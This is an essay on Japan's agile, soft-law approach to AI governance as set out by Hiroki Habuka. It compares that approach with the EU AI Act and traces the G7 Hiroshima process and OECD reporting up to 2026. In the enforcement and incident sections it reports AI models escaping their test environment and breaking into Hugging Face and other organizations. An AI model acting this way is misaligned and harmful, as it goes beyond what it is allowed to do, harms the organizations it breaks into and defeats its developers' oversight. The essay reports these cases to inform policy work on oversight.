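# Hiroki Habuka's case for Japan's agile, soft-law AI governance as a G7 model

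## The 2023 paper and the idea of agile governance

For most of the past decade, Japan tried to limit the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly by publishing guidance and relying on companies to follow it, rather than by passing laws with penalties. It also had a few binding rules for particular industries. Its officials called this method agile governance, in which many parties share the work of governing a technology and keep revising the rules and guidance as the technology changes. Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer and former official of Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), made the case for it to foreign readers in *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published on 14 February 2023.

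The occasion for Habuka's paper was Japan's 2023 presidency of the Group of Seven (G7), the forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Habuka expected the group's digital ministers to discuss AI and thought Japan's own approach might carry considerable weight in those talks. He concluded that Japan had "a promising position" from which to move cooperation forward, but he did not offer its system as a template for others to copy. The paper came out three months before the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, its voluntary scheme for developers of advanced AI, so the paper cannot have been a design for that scheme.

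According to his CSIS biography, Habuka was METI's deputy director for global digital governance, led projects there on AI, privacy and online platforms, and was a lead author of the ministry's white papers on agile governance. When he credits Japan with a clear and consistent vision, he is therefore partly judging his own work. The paper is a good guide to the Japanese government's aims but a weaker guide to whether it achieved them. It also covers an earlier generation of AI. It discusses systems that rank search results, trade shares, drive cars and help to inspect industrial plants, but not chatbots or the large models behind them.

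Hard law means legally binding rules, usually backed by orders, fines or other penalties. Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that the state issues or endorses but that carry no legal penalty. Japanese ministries use the term "soft law" too. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), for example, describes the AI Guidelines for Business of April 2024 as soft law without legally binding force. Habuka notes in an easily missed parenthesis that he counts both hard and soft law as "regulation", so a company can ignore many of the "AI regulations" he lists without breaking any law.

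### The Social Principles

In Habuka's account, Japan's policy is based on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the Cabinet Office issued in March 2019 (CSIS, 2025). The document sets out three basic philosophies: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. These are followed by seven principles: human-centricity; education and literacy; privacy; security; fair competition; fairness, accountability and transparency; and innovation.

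Habuka reads this document as aiming to realize the three philosophies through AI rather than to restrict AI to protect them, and this reading shapes the rest of his argument. He finds the same priority in the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which open with inclusive growth and well-being.

The difference affects what a regulator must consider before delaying a useful system for safety's sake. If the values only need protection from AI, the delay sacrifices some money and convenience. If AI is also a means to those values, the delay sets back the values themselves. METI (2021) notes in *Governance Innovation Ver. 2* that older people in depopulated rural areas have few ways of getting about, and that automated vehicles and drones could serve them at any hour. A rule that keeps such vehicles off the road may prevent accidents, but it also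 leaves those people at home, and a regulator who follows Habuka has to count both effects. The seven principles don't settle how to weigh such conflicts. They include both privacy and innovation, for example, but don't establish which should give way when a product advances one and harms the other.

### How agile governance works

METI set up a study group on new governance models in 2019, and the group developed the idea over three reports. The reports looked beyond AI to "Society 5.0", the government's name for a society in which sensors, networks and algorithms closely connect the digital and physical worlds. *Governance Innovation* (METI, 2020) described the problem. Under the familiar model, legislators write detailed duties, inspectors check on them at intervals, and courts punish violations. That suits a society that changes slowly, where people make the decisions and business mostly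 stays within national borders. Software fits none of those conditions well, and the companies that build it know far more about it than any ministry does. The 2021 report named the alternative and set out its cycle, and *Agile Governance Update* (METI, 2022) discussed how to run it.

The cycle begins with an analysis of conditions and risks, followed by setting goals. Legislators set the minimum that everyone must reach, such as safety or fair competition, and each company sets further goals for its own product. METI's 2021 report uses the example of an online marketplace, whose operator might aim to match sellers and shoppers efficiently, keep competition among sellers fair, protect shoppers' privacy and resolve disputes quickly.

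The company then designs the controls, which may be technical or organizational. The marketplace could build its ranking algorithm with fairness in mind, appoint a chief privacy officer and disclose the main factors that decide where a seller appears. At this stage, ministries bring companies, users, engineers and lawyers together to write guidelines and standards, which are most helpful to small firms that cannot afford their own compliance staff.

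Once the system is running, the company monitors it, with live data where possible, and explains its goals, risks and results to the people it affects. It also has to give them a way to seek redress. METI wanted firms to "comply and explain", a deliberate change from the "comply or explain" rule in Japan's code for listed companies, which lets a firm either follow a principle or explain why it doesn't. METI had grounds for the change, since 28 percent of the companies that responded to a survey cited in its 2022 report said they were complying only formally and had yet to put some of the measures into real effect. That figure is also a problem for anyone who wants to govern by non-binding code.

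Evaluation runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the company and outside parties check whether the system met its goals, and the company redesigns it if it did not. This is the plan-do-check-act routine of ordinary business management. In the outer loop, they reassess the conditions and risks and ask whether the goals still make sense. Evaluation can therefore lead to changes in a company's software, a ministry's guideline, a statute, or the choice between them. In its 2021 report, METI asks reviewers to consider whether an aim needs a law or would be better served by a guideline, a standard or a voluntary rule.

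The study group favored what METI's 2020 report calls "co-regulation", which differs from self-regulation in that the law sets the goals, though private parties write much of the detail. The group also wanted serious consequences for failure. Under the scheme in the 2022 report, companies would be strictly liable for accidents, whether or not they were at fault. If the risk was foreseeable, the company would have to provide information and compensate the victims. If the risk was unforeseeable, prosecutors would hold off as long as the company shared what it knew, cooperated with investigators and pledged improvements. A company that refused would face substantial fines and could lose its certification.

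That scheme was a proposal, and the law that Habuka describes a year later looks quite different. By early 2023 Japan had the guidance that agile governance for AI calls for, but little of the liability. A person harmed by an AI system generally had to show negligence, which is hard to do when nobody can predict the system's output or trace its cause. Japan's Product Liability Act lightens the burden of proof, but only for tangible objects, so it might cover a robot's body but not the program that controls it. Habuka treats the threat of a lawsuit as one reason companies need guidance, but by his own description that threat was much weaker than his former colleagues had thought necessary.

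The study group wanted law to state the result it requires and leave the method open, which is different from deregulation. George Shishido, the group's vice chair, wrote in the 2020 report that its members were "not aiming merely for the easing of regulations". According to the 2022 report, detailed rules may still be the right tool for extremely dangerous facilities such as nuclear power plants. The group also acknowledged that a law that states only a goal gives officials wide discretion and can leave businesses unsure what they may not do, so that some do too much and others too little. Guidelines reduce that uncertainty, but if officials enforce them as though they were law, the old rigidity returns.

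Many countries already review their statutes every few years, but agile governance calls for more frequent evaluation and, more importantly, a broader scope. METI wanted evaluation to draw continuously on operating data and on disputes as they arise. An ordinary review clause sends one statute back to the legislature, whereas METI's cycle also covers the guidelines beneath the statute and the controls inside each company, and opens the rule's purpose to discussion as well as its wording.

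### Regulation on AI

Habuka divides Japan's measures into "regulation on AI", which includes rules and guidance for managing the technology's risks, and "regulation for AI", which includes legal reforms that remove obstacles to using it.

On the risk side, the central document is METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), from an expert group that included lawyers, engineers, auditing specialists and consumer representatives. Habuka quotes the group as finding "legally-binding horizontal requirements for AI systems" to be "unnecessary at the moment". Horizontal requirements apply to AI in every sector, and the European Commission had proposed a law of this kind, the EU AI Act, less than three months before. The phrase "at the moment" limits the finding to 2021, and agile governance requires reviewing it when conditions change.

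Instead of a general law, METI gave companies its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles, which the OECD describes as practical guidance for developers and operators on applying the Social Principles. The guidelines set out action targets with examples and explain how to build and update a company's internal oversight based on the agile cycle. Other official guidance covers the use of camera images and supplies model clauses for AI contracts. Some large firms went on to write their own procedures. Fujitsu published a guide to assessing the ethical impact of AI, and Sony built its AI ethics guidelines into its quality management system. Habuka cites public opinion as a motive alongside the risk of lawsuits. Companies had abandoned some AI projects because of criticism, mainly over privacy, and not necessarily because they had broken any rule.

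Japan did have binding rules for certain sectors, none of which banned AI as such. Under the Digital Platform Transparency Act, large online malls, app stores and digital advertising businesses must disclose information including the key factors that determine their search rankings. METI's 2022 report presents the Act as the agile cycle written into law. A platform company sets up its own procedures and must send the minister a self-assessment. The minister reviews it, listens to business partners, consumers and academics, and publishes the result. In METI's words, the company is then "required to voluntarily work towards improving" its fairness and transparency, and the publicity is supposed to make it do so.

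The rule for high-speed traders is more conventional. Firms that trade by fast algorithm must register with the government, maintain a risk management system and keep records of their transactions. In competition policy, the Japan Fair Trade Commission studied how algorithms might help companies form cartels and concluded that the existing Antimonopoly Act could deal with most of the problems. "Soft law" is thus a fair label for Japan's general approach to AI in 2023, although binding laws also applied to some uses of it.

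### Regulation for AI

Habuka gives equal weight to the second heading, where Japan readily used hard law. Revised road laws that took effect in 2020 allowed Level 3 automated driving, in which the car drives itself under set conditions but a person must be ready to take over. According to METI's *AI Governance in Japan*, the government set safety standards for the equipment as part of the same reform. Honda released the first legally approved Level 3 car in 2021. A further amendment was due to take effect on 1 April 2023 and would allow Level 4, in which the car needs no human fallback within its operating conditions.

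Japan also amended its copyright law to make clear that downloading or processing data to develop AI models does not infringe copyright. Habuka dates the amendment to 2017, but the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in May 2018, and it took effect in January 2019.

The broadest effort was the Digital Rincho, an ad hoc commission that the cabinet established in November 2021, chaired by the prime minister. It targeted the many older rules that assume a person is physically present, which require paper documents, on-site or periodic inspections, or a full-time employee at a site. Habuka puts the number of rules for review at about 5,000. The commission adopted agile governance as one of its principles, meaning that rules should specify the required result and let businesses decide how to achieve it.

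Plant safety offers an example of such a change. Under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, an ordinary plant must stop once a year for a safety inspection. Under a system that began in 2017, certified operators still have the full duty to inspect, but they can do so without stopping the plant for up to eight years. According to METI, a facility qualifies by introducing technology such as networked sensors and real-time data and by having an advanced system of risk management. Over eight years, an ordinary plant shuts down eight times, while a certified plant may need to shut down only once. If each stoppage took 30 days, a figure assumed for illustration, certification would add 210 days of production.

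This is the best of Habuka's examples, because the safety goal stays the same while the means of meeting it change, and a company must provide better evidence to get more freedom. But it is limited evidence for agile governance. The system predates METI's study group by two years, so it did not come from the theory. Habuka also gives no accident figures for certified plants, and without them readers cannot tell whether running continuously for eight years is as safe as the annual stop it replaced. He acknowledges that it "remains to be seen" which AI systems will satisfy the reformed rules. He wanted Japan to answer that question with global standards in mind, which was one of his reasons for turning to the G7.

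## The argument against binding rules, and the contrast with the EU AI Act

Habuka's argument for keeping most AI guidance non-binding has four premises, although he does not number them:

1. AI changes too fast for detailed, fixed rules, which may also stifle innovation.
2. Existing law already covers most of the harm AI can do.
3. Large companies have to govern their AI well anyway, because the public will otherwise reject their services.
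4. Countries with binding AI laws and countries without them share goals and recommend similar practices, so they differ mainly in legal force.

In February 2023, the alternative of binding AI rules existed mostly as drafts. One of them, the EU AI Act, has since become law, and its record is relevant to all four premises.

### Two groups of G7 countries

Habuka's CSIS paper sorts the G7 into two groups. Category 1 countries take a "holistic and hard-law-based" approach, in which a general law places duties on at least high-risk AI and punishes violations with significant sanctions. Category 2 countries take a "sector-specific and soft-law-based" approach. They rely on guidance for AI in general and add binding rules in some sectors on matters such as transparency and data protection.

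Habuka put France, Germany and Italy in Category 1 because the EU AI Act would apply to them, and Canada because its government had proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He put Japan, the United Kingdom and, "at this moment", the United States in Category 2, but he thought the United States might move towards Category 1 if Congress passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act or a similar law.

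Neither bill became law. Canada's lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The American bill, introduced in 2022, expired with the outgoing Congress a month before Habuka's paper came out. Its sponsors introduced another version later in 2023, which expired in January 2025. Of the four countries he placed in Category 1, only the three EU members got the comprehensive law he expected. Bills fail for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about the merits of hard law, but it means Japan was less isolated than the paper's grouping implied.

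### The EU AI Act from draft to December 2026

The 2021 draft that Habuka knew sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, and the adopted law keeps them. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, the top level covers banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school. The next level, high risk, includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps a surgical robot operate safely. The third level covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, which must tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems, which make up the fourth level.

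Sorting AI by use works well for a program with one purpose but less well for a large language model, which one customer may use to write advertisements and another to screen job applicants. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) explains that the Parliament and the Council of the EU added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The final text appeared in July 2024.

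Developers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Insurance Journal, 2025). For models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced systems, developers must also evaluate the model, test it against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025).

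The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It would take 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, about twelve days to reach that figure. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

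A company that engages in a banned practice risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For developers of general-purpose models, the limit is €15 million or 3 percent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The law, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national authorities.

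| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines and enforcement for general-purpose models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
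| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

### Can binding rules keep up?

Habuka's first premise, that regulation struggles to match the speed and complexity of AI, comes from METI's 2021 report. He adds that compliance costs and vague requirements may stifle innovation, but he calls this "a concern" and does not estimate how much innovation would be lost.

One answer is to put the duty in the law and the technical detail somewhere easier to change. The EU tried this in two parts of the AI Act. For high-risk systems, the Act sets the requirements and leaves European standards bodies to work out how to meet them, and a company that follows the resulting standards is presumed to comply. For the most advanced models, the Commission can change the computation threshold without a new law.

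Neither mechanism has been quick so far. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. It was still 10^25 when the amended Act came into force in July.

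Japan moved faster with its guidance. The government published its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024 and had updated them twice by March 2025, according to Yoshinaga (2025) in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*. This speed is an advantage, but it is partly because the guidelines aren't binding, and a ministry can revise a text quickly when nobody risks a fine for misreading it.

The Omnibus offers evidence for both sides. It shows that the EU can amend a binding law within two years, and the same amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned "nudification" apps, which barely figured in the debate in 2021. But the lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment merely gave the EU more time and left the Act's main fault in place, which is that it demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, having the standards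 sooner would not have fixed the high-risk chapter.

Habuka's premise is therefore a fairly good argument against binding rules on technical detail, but a much weaker one against a simple duty, such as reporting a serious incident, which does not go out of date when the technology changes.

### Does existing law cover the harm?

The best evidence for the second premise is the Japan Fair Trade Commission's finding that the Antimonopoly Act could deal with most problems of collusion by algorithm. If rival sellers agree to let one program set their prices, they have formed a cartel, and the law can reach them without mentioning software. The word "most" allows for exceptions such as the hard case, in which programs each learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Similarly, Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information binds any organization that collects or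 uses personal data, with or without AI.

These are favorable examples, however, because in each of them a public authority can investigate. Someone injured by an AI system usually has to bring the case alone. Habuka concedes that negligence is hard to prove and that Japan's product liability law does not cover standalone software. A worker injured by a warehouse robot because of a fault in its control software may have a product liability claim against the robot's maker, but someone harmed by the same fault in a purely digital service has to prove negligence.

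The European Commission makes the same point in defending the AI Act. It accepts that existing law gives some protection but calls it insufficient, because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision and so cannot tell whether it treated them unfairly. For example, a law against discrimination does little to help a rejected job applicant who has no way to detect it.

This gap is the weakest point in Habuka's argument, but an AI Act is only one way to close it. A country could leave AI development unregulated and change its liability law, as his former colleagues at METI proposed in 2022. The EU changed some of its liability rules in a separate 2024 directive, which counts software as a product and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws. So the objection shows that Japan needed more hard law than it had in 2023, but not that it needed a law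 covering AI in every sector.

### What happens when a company declines?

Habuka's third premise applies only to AI operators "with a large market and social impact". He argues that markets and society will not accept these operators' services unless the operators manage the risks. He had some evidence, since Japanese companies had dropped lawful AI projects after public criticism.

Kyoko Yoshinaga, a scholar of technology law at Keio University, explains more fully why Japanese companies follow guidelines. Those that ignore them may lose their reputation or government support, or bring stricter regulation on themselves. The government also invites leading companies onto the commissions that draft the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. Yoshinaga believes companies fear reputational damage far more than legal penalties.

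Reputational pressure works only when the public can see the harm and knows whom to blame. A biased hiring program may reject thousands of people who never learn that it exists. A small supplier has less reputation to lose, and a foreign developer may have no long relationship with a Japanese ministry. METI's own survey also showed that some companies comply with a code only formally.

Two of the pressures on Yoshinaga's list, the loss of government support and the prospect of tighter rules, come from the state. When companies comply because of these pressures, soft law succeeds because hard law or public money backs it. Yoshinaga acknowledges that the model "rests on the premise of trust and voluntary compliance" and that the government may need stronger measures if trust fails. Under the system Habuka described, if a company refused to comply, a ministry could publish more guidance, use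 any sector law that applied, or ask the Diet for new powers. Japan's government later faced this problem when some companies did not cooperate with its inquiries.

### How much does legal force matter?

For his fourth premise, Habuka compared Category 1's draft laws with Category 2's guidance. Both follow the OECD's principles, and under both, providers of at least some high-risk AI should inform the people concerned, assess the likely impact and keep records. The draft laws also left so much open that companies in either category would have to decide for themselves how to explain an algorithm in plain language or evaluate a risk that is hard to quantify.

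The comparison leaves out the EU's bans, where the two approaches differed in substance as well as in legal force. The 2021 draft of the AI Act already prohibited some uses, including social scoring by public authorities, whereas Habuka reports that no Japanese rule prohibited the use of AI as such.

The resemblance is real elsewhere, and the EU has since moved a little towards Category 2. The EU's Omnibus weakened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI into a duty to "take measures to support" their learning. It also moved most requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the machinery law, a change it calls a "sectoral approach". But both sets of rules remain binding.

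Legal force matters most when a company and a government disagree, or after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

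The Commission's powers over such models took effect days later. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, treats this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents. Under the Japanese system that Habuka described, no ministry could have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model in this way.

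Binding rules also have limits. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it does not, the EU's strong powers exclude one of the cases where they are most needed. Even so, the Commission could open an investigation and send formal questions, while a government with only guidelines has to rely on the company to answer voluntarily.

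### Credit scoring under both systems

Lending shows how the two approaches treat the same technology. Until 2020, Japan's Installment Sales Act required credit card companies to assess how much credit to allow using a statutory formula based on annual income, family structure and other factors. A reform that year lets certified companies use data and AI instead. The formula might have given a freelance designer with a low declared income and a perfect record of paying bills a small credit limit, while a model that considers the payment record could justify a larger one. Habuka counts this reform as regulation *for* AI.

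The EU's first concern is that the model will treat the person it scores unfairly. The AI Act lists systems that evaluate creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud (artificialintelligenceact.eu). High-risk systems have to meet requirements on risk management, transparency, human oversight and data governance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* distinguishes these requirements from the outright ban on social scoring. The developer has to check whether the training data suit the people the system will score, and the lender needs someone who can question and overrule a result. The Omnibus also allows both of them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where they need it to detect and correct bias.

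Those requirements are not yet in force for lenders. The Omnibus deferred the duties for credit assessment, among other uses, to December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased. The Commission is still consulting on what the category includes, and McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes its guidelines as a draft. Until the duties apply, credit applicants in the EU depend on data protection and consumer credit law.

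In December 2026, a Japanese card company needs a certificate before it can replace the formula with AI, while the AI Act's requirements for credit scoring are still a year away. Despite its reputation for soft law, Japan has had the more immediate binding control on this use. But the two controls serve different purposes. Habuka describes the Japanese certificate as permission to use a new method and mentions no duty to test the model for bias or explain a refusal. If the designer's application fails because of a flaw in the model, the EU's rules will at least require someone to have looked for that flaw beforehand. In Japan, the designer would probably run into the liability gap.

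### Guidelines with money attached

Some Japanese guidelines are also less voluntary than they appear. Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi, lawyers at Baker McKenzie, point to the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and data, which aim to protect farmers' know-how when they share data with technology companies. No law makes these guidelines binding, but when a farmer or cooperative buys smart farming equipment with a government subsidy, the system's service contract has to comply with them. Okada and Igarashi ask whether this is still soft law or what some scholars call "semi-hard law".

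Public procurement works similarly. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI, and Yoshinaga explains that it applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business throughout government contracting. A company that ignores those principles in its private business may still have to accept them to win a public contract.

On their own, the farming guidelines are soft law, since nobody is fined for disregarding them. But once their terms are in a contract, a supplier that breaks them can face a claim for breach, and a supplier that rejects them loses the subsidized customers. The more a company needs public money, the closer these voluntary guidelines come to being compulsory for it.

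Attaching conditions to subsidies and government contracts helps Habuka's case because, without a general AI law, it gives the government leverage over companies that decline to follow voluntary guidance. But it also weakens his description of Japan's approach as non-binding, and it reduces accountability, since a ministry can tighten a funding condition without a vote in the Diet. The government has no such leverage over a large foreign developer that wants neither subsidies nor government contracts, which can reject the terms and keep selling to other customers.

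The EU also uses voluntary documents. Its code of practice for general-purpose models has "limited legal effect", according to the European Union's Omnibus, and developers can decline to sign it. But Mätzler points out that a developer that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act in some other way.

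## What Habuka proposed to the G7 and what the G7 adopted

If G7 countries with and without binding AI laws recommend much the same practices, they can cooperate without first agreeing on whose approach is better. Habuka expected the 2023 talks to focus on what countries with such different approaches could do together. In his CSIS paper, he suggests three steps, ranked from "relatively easy" to ambitious.

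### Three steps and two conditions

The easy step is to share AI incidents and good practice. Habuka argues that rules should meet a concrete need and be proportionate to it, and that regulators cannot judge need or proportionality from abstract principles. They need to know where AI has caused harm and which technical, organizational or social measures worked. Suppose a hospital finds that a diagnostic program fails on images from a new type of scanner. If its government passes the case on, regulators elsewhere can look for the same fault. Sharing such cases requires no change in any country's law, but it does require someone to admit the failure.

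When a practice proves useful in many cases, countries could turn it into an international standard. In countries with a binding AI law, a standard would clarify vaguely worded duties. In countries that rely on guidance, it would give the public and the courts a basis for judging whether a company had acted responsibly. The EU and the United States had already published a joint roadmap on measuring trustworthy AI in December 2022, and Japan was leading working groups on the AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

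The most ambitious step is interoperability, under which a certificate or assessment made for one country's rules also counts in another. A company that had assessed the impact of its hiring software for Canadian regulators could then submit the same assessment in Japan. This requires each government to trust the other's procedures and recognize them in its own rules or contracts. Habuka thought it was too early to discuss details before countries had adopted their AI laws, but he wanted them to pursue the two easier steps with interoperability in mind.

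He attached two conditions, both taken from agile governance. Governments must do this with outside experts and the people AI governance is supposed to benefit, and they must keep revising the methods.

### From the Hiroshima summit to a code of conduct

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The G7's digital ministers met in April, and its leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, where they launched the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI.

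In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a June 2023 CSIS commentary, Habuka observed that the G7 had not tried to harmonize its members' policies at the two meetings. It had called for interoperability and supported technical standards, as he had hoped, but he saw problems with both. All the members agreed that rules should be "risk-based", but the EU classifies systems by purpose, while the American framework for managing AI risk relies on estimates of how likely and how severe the harm from each system would be. Habuka suspected that the shared term meant little more than "necessary and proportional". The G7 texts also did not explain how standards would connect to national law, so a company might meet an international standard and still face conflicting rules at home and abroad.

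In October 2023 the G7 published eleven guiding principles for organizations that develop advanced AI, along with a code of conduct that turns them into eleven actions. In December its ministers adopted a wider package, which added a twelfth principle on responsible use and addressed the principles to everyone involved with AI.

Under the code, developers should test their models throughout development and use, including by "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should also watch for misuse after release, publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and work on watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content. The code carries no penalties and does not define "advanced" AI precisely.

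Habuka returned to the code in May 2024 with David Socol de la Osa, a legal scholar at Hitotsubashi University, in CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. They welcomed the code as a common reference for the G7 but judged that it "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance". They wanted agreed definitions, a list of typical risks, and standard formats for transparency and incident reports. They also suggested certification and repeated audits for high-risk advanced systems, and asked the G7 to discuss shifting the burden of proof so that victims could win compensation more easily. This was a demanding list for a defender of soft law, because it would have kept the code voluntary while adding several of the things that make binding rules effective.

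### How a company reports

At first there was no agreed way to check whether companies followed the code. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 committed to developing one with the OECD, which launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk identification, security, content authentication and research.

A company answers the questions online and attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. This takes about three to four hours, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Under the pilot's rules, the OECD secretariat checks that the company is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The secretariat does not check whether the answers are true. It can remove a company from the public list for giving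 inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would usually have to discover the problem.

By 30 November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from about 44 organizations, 25 in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each reported twice. The organizations also include a French public transport operator, a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies, so the total overstates how many developers of advanced AI have taken part. None of the organizations is a Chinese company. Nine that reported in 2025 had not reported again, including SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which had both pledged to complete the new version.

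That version, released on 28 May 2026 alongside the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris, has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers (OECD (2026)). It also combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organizations report a practice before reading how each carries it out.

### What the reports reveal

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough independent study of the first round. It draws on 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across a whole company, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two, which made comparison difficult.

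Most answers were general and hard to verify, partly because many questions were only about whether an organization did something. Companies described their red-teaming programs but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and many did not distinguish measures already in place from those they were planning. But Bogen and colleagues noticed that some leading model developers, which had the most to report, also stayed vague or answered with links to their own documents.

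Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and had got technical, legal and executive staff talking to one another. But according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants "strongly object" to being ranked on their reports because ranking could penalize honesty. The worry is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. Yet Habuka's argument relies on the public to reject companies that manage AI badly, and the public can't do that if it can't tell good reports from bad ones.

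The second round produced more usable information. OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, analyzes 31 reports filed between June and September. Twenty-six of the organizations build or deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Twenty of those reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach as well as the model itself. Such gaps tended to be harder to see in the first round, where reports described practices in general prose. But the reports are still the companies' own accounts. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risk, says the new version improves on the first but argues that reporting frameworks should make companies link each measure to the risk it addresses.

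### How far the three steps have come

The G7 has done half of the easy step. The reports form a public collection of good practice that did not exist in 2023. The code also encourages companies to share information about incidents, but the G7's scheme still lacks the common format that Habuka and Socol de la Osa requested in 2024. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent break-ins by AI agents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. Even binding rules left gaps. Californian officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, and the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

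Habuka probably ranked this step as easy because it needs no agreement between legal systems. But companies have more reason to share good practice, which is close to advertising, than incidents, which may invite lawsuits. Voluntary schemes will probably collect plenty of reports on good practice and too few on incidents, so a duty to report incidents may need legal force even if most of the code does not.

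Progress on standards has come mostly from outside the G7. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023, and the G7 asks companies in its Hiroshima code to help develop and use such standards. Habuka noticed in June 2023 that standards were not linked to national law, and this remains a problem.

The Hiroshima process does not yet provide interoperability as Habuka's 2023 paper uses the term. The OECD states that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, and that a listing does not certify compliance even with the Hiroshima code. Companies do have some overlap in paperwork. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a June 2026 comparison by the French AI safety center CeSIA, which found that 80 percent of the new version's questions concern matters that EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent align strongly or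 partly with the EU requirements, or about 46 percent of all the questions.

A company that has prepared evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report. The savings run mainly in that direction, since a Japanese developer cannot meet its EU duties by submitting its Hiroshima report. A proposal in Japan would, however, let the reports count towards new Japanese legal duties. Recognition between countries is also harder when only one requires an assessment, because the other has no equivalent document to offer.

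### Resemblance and influence

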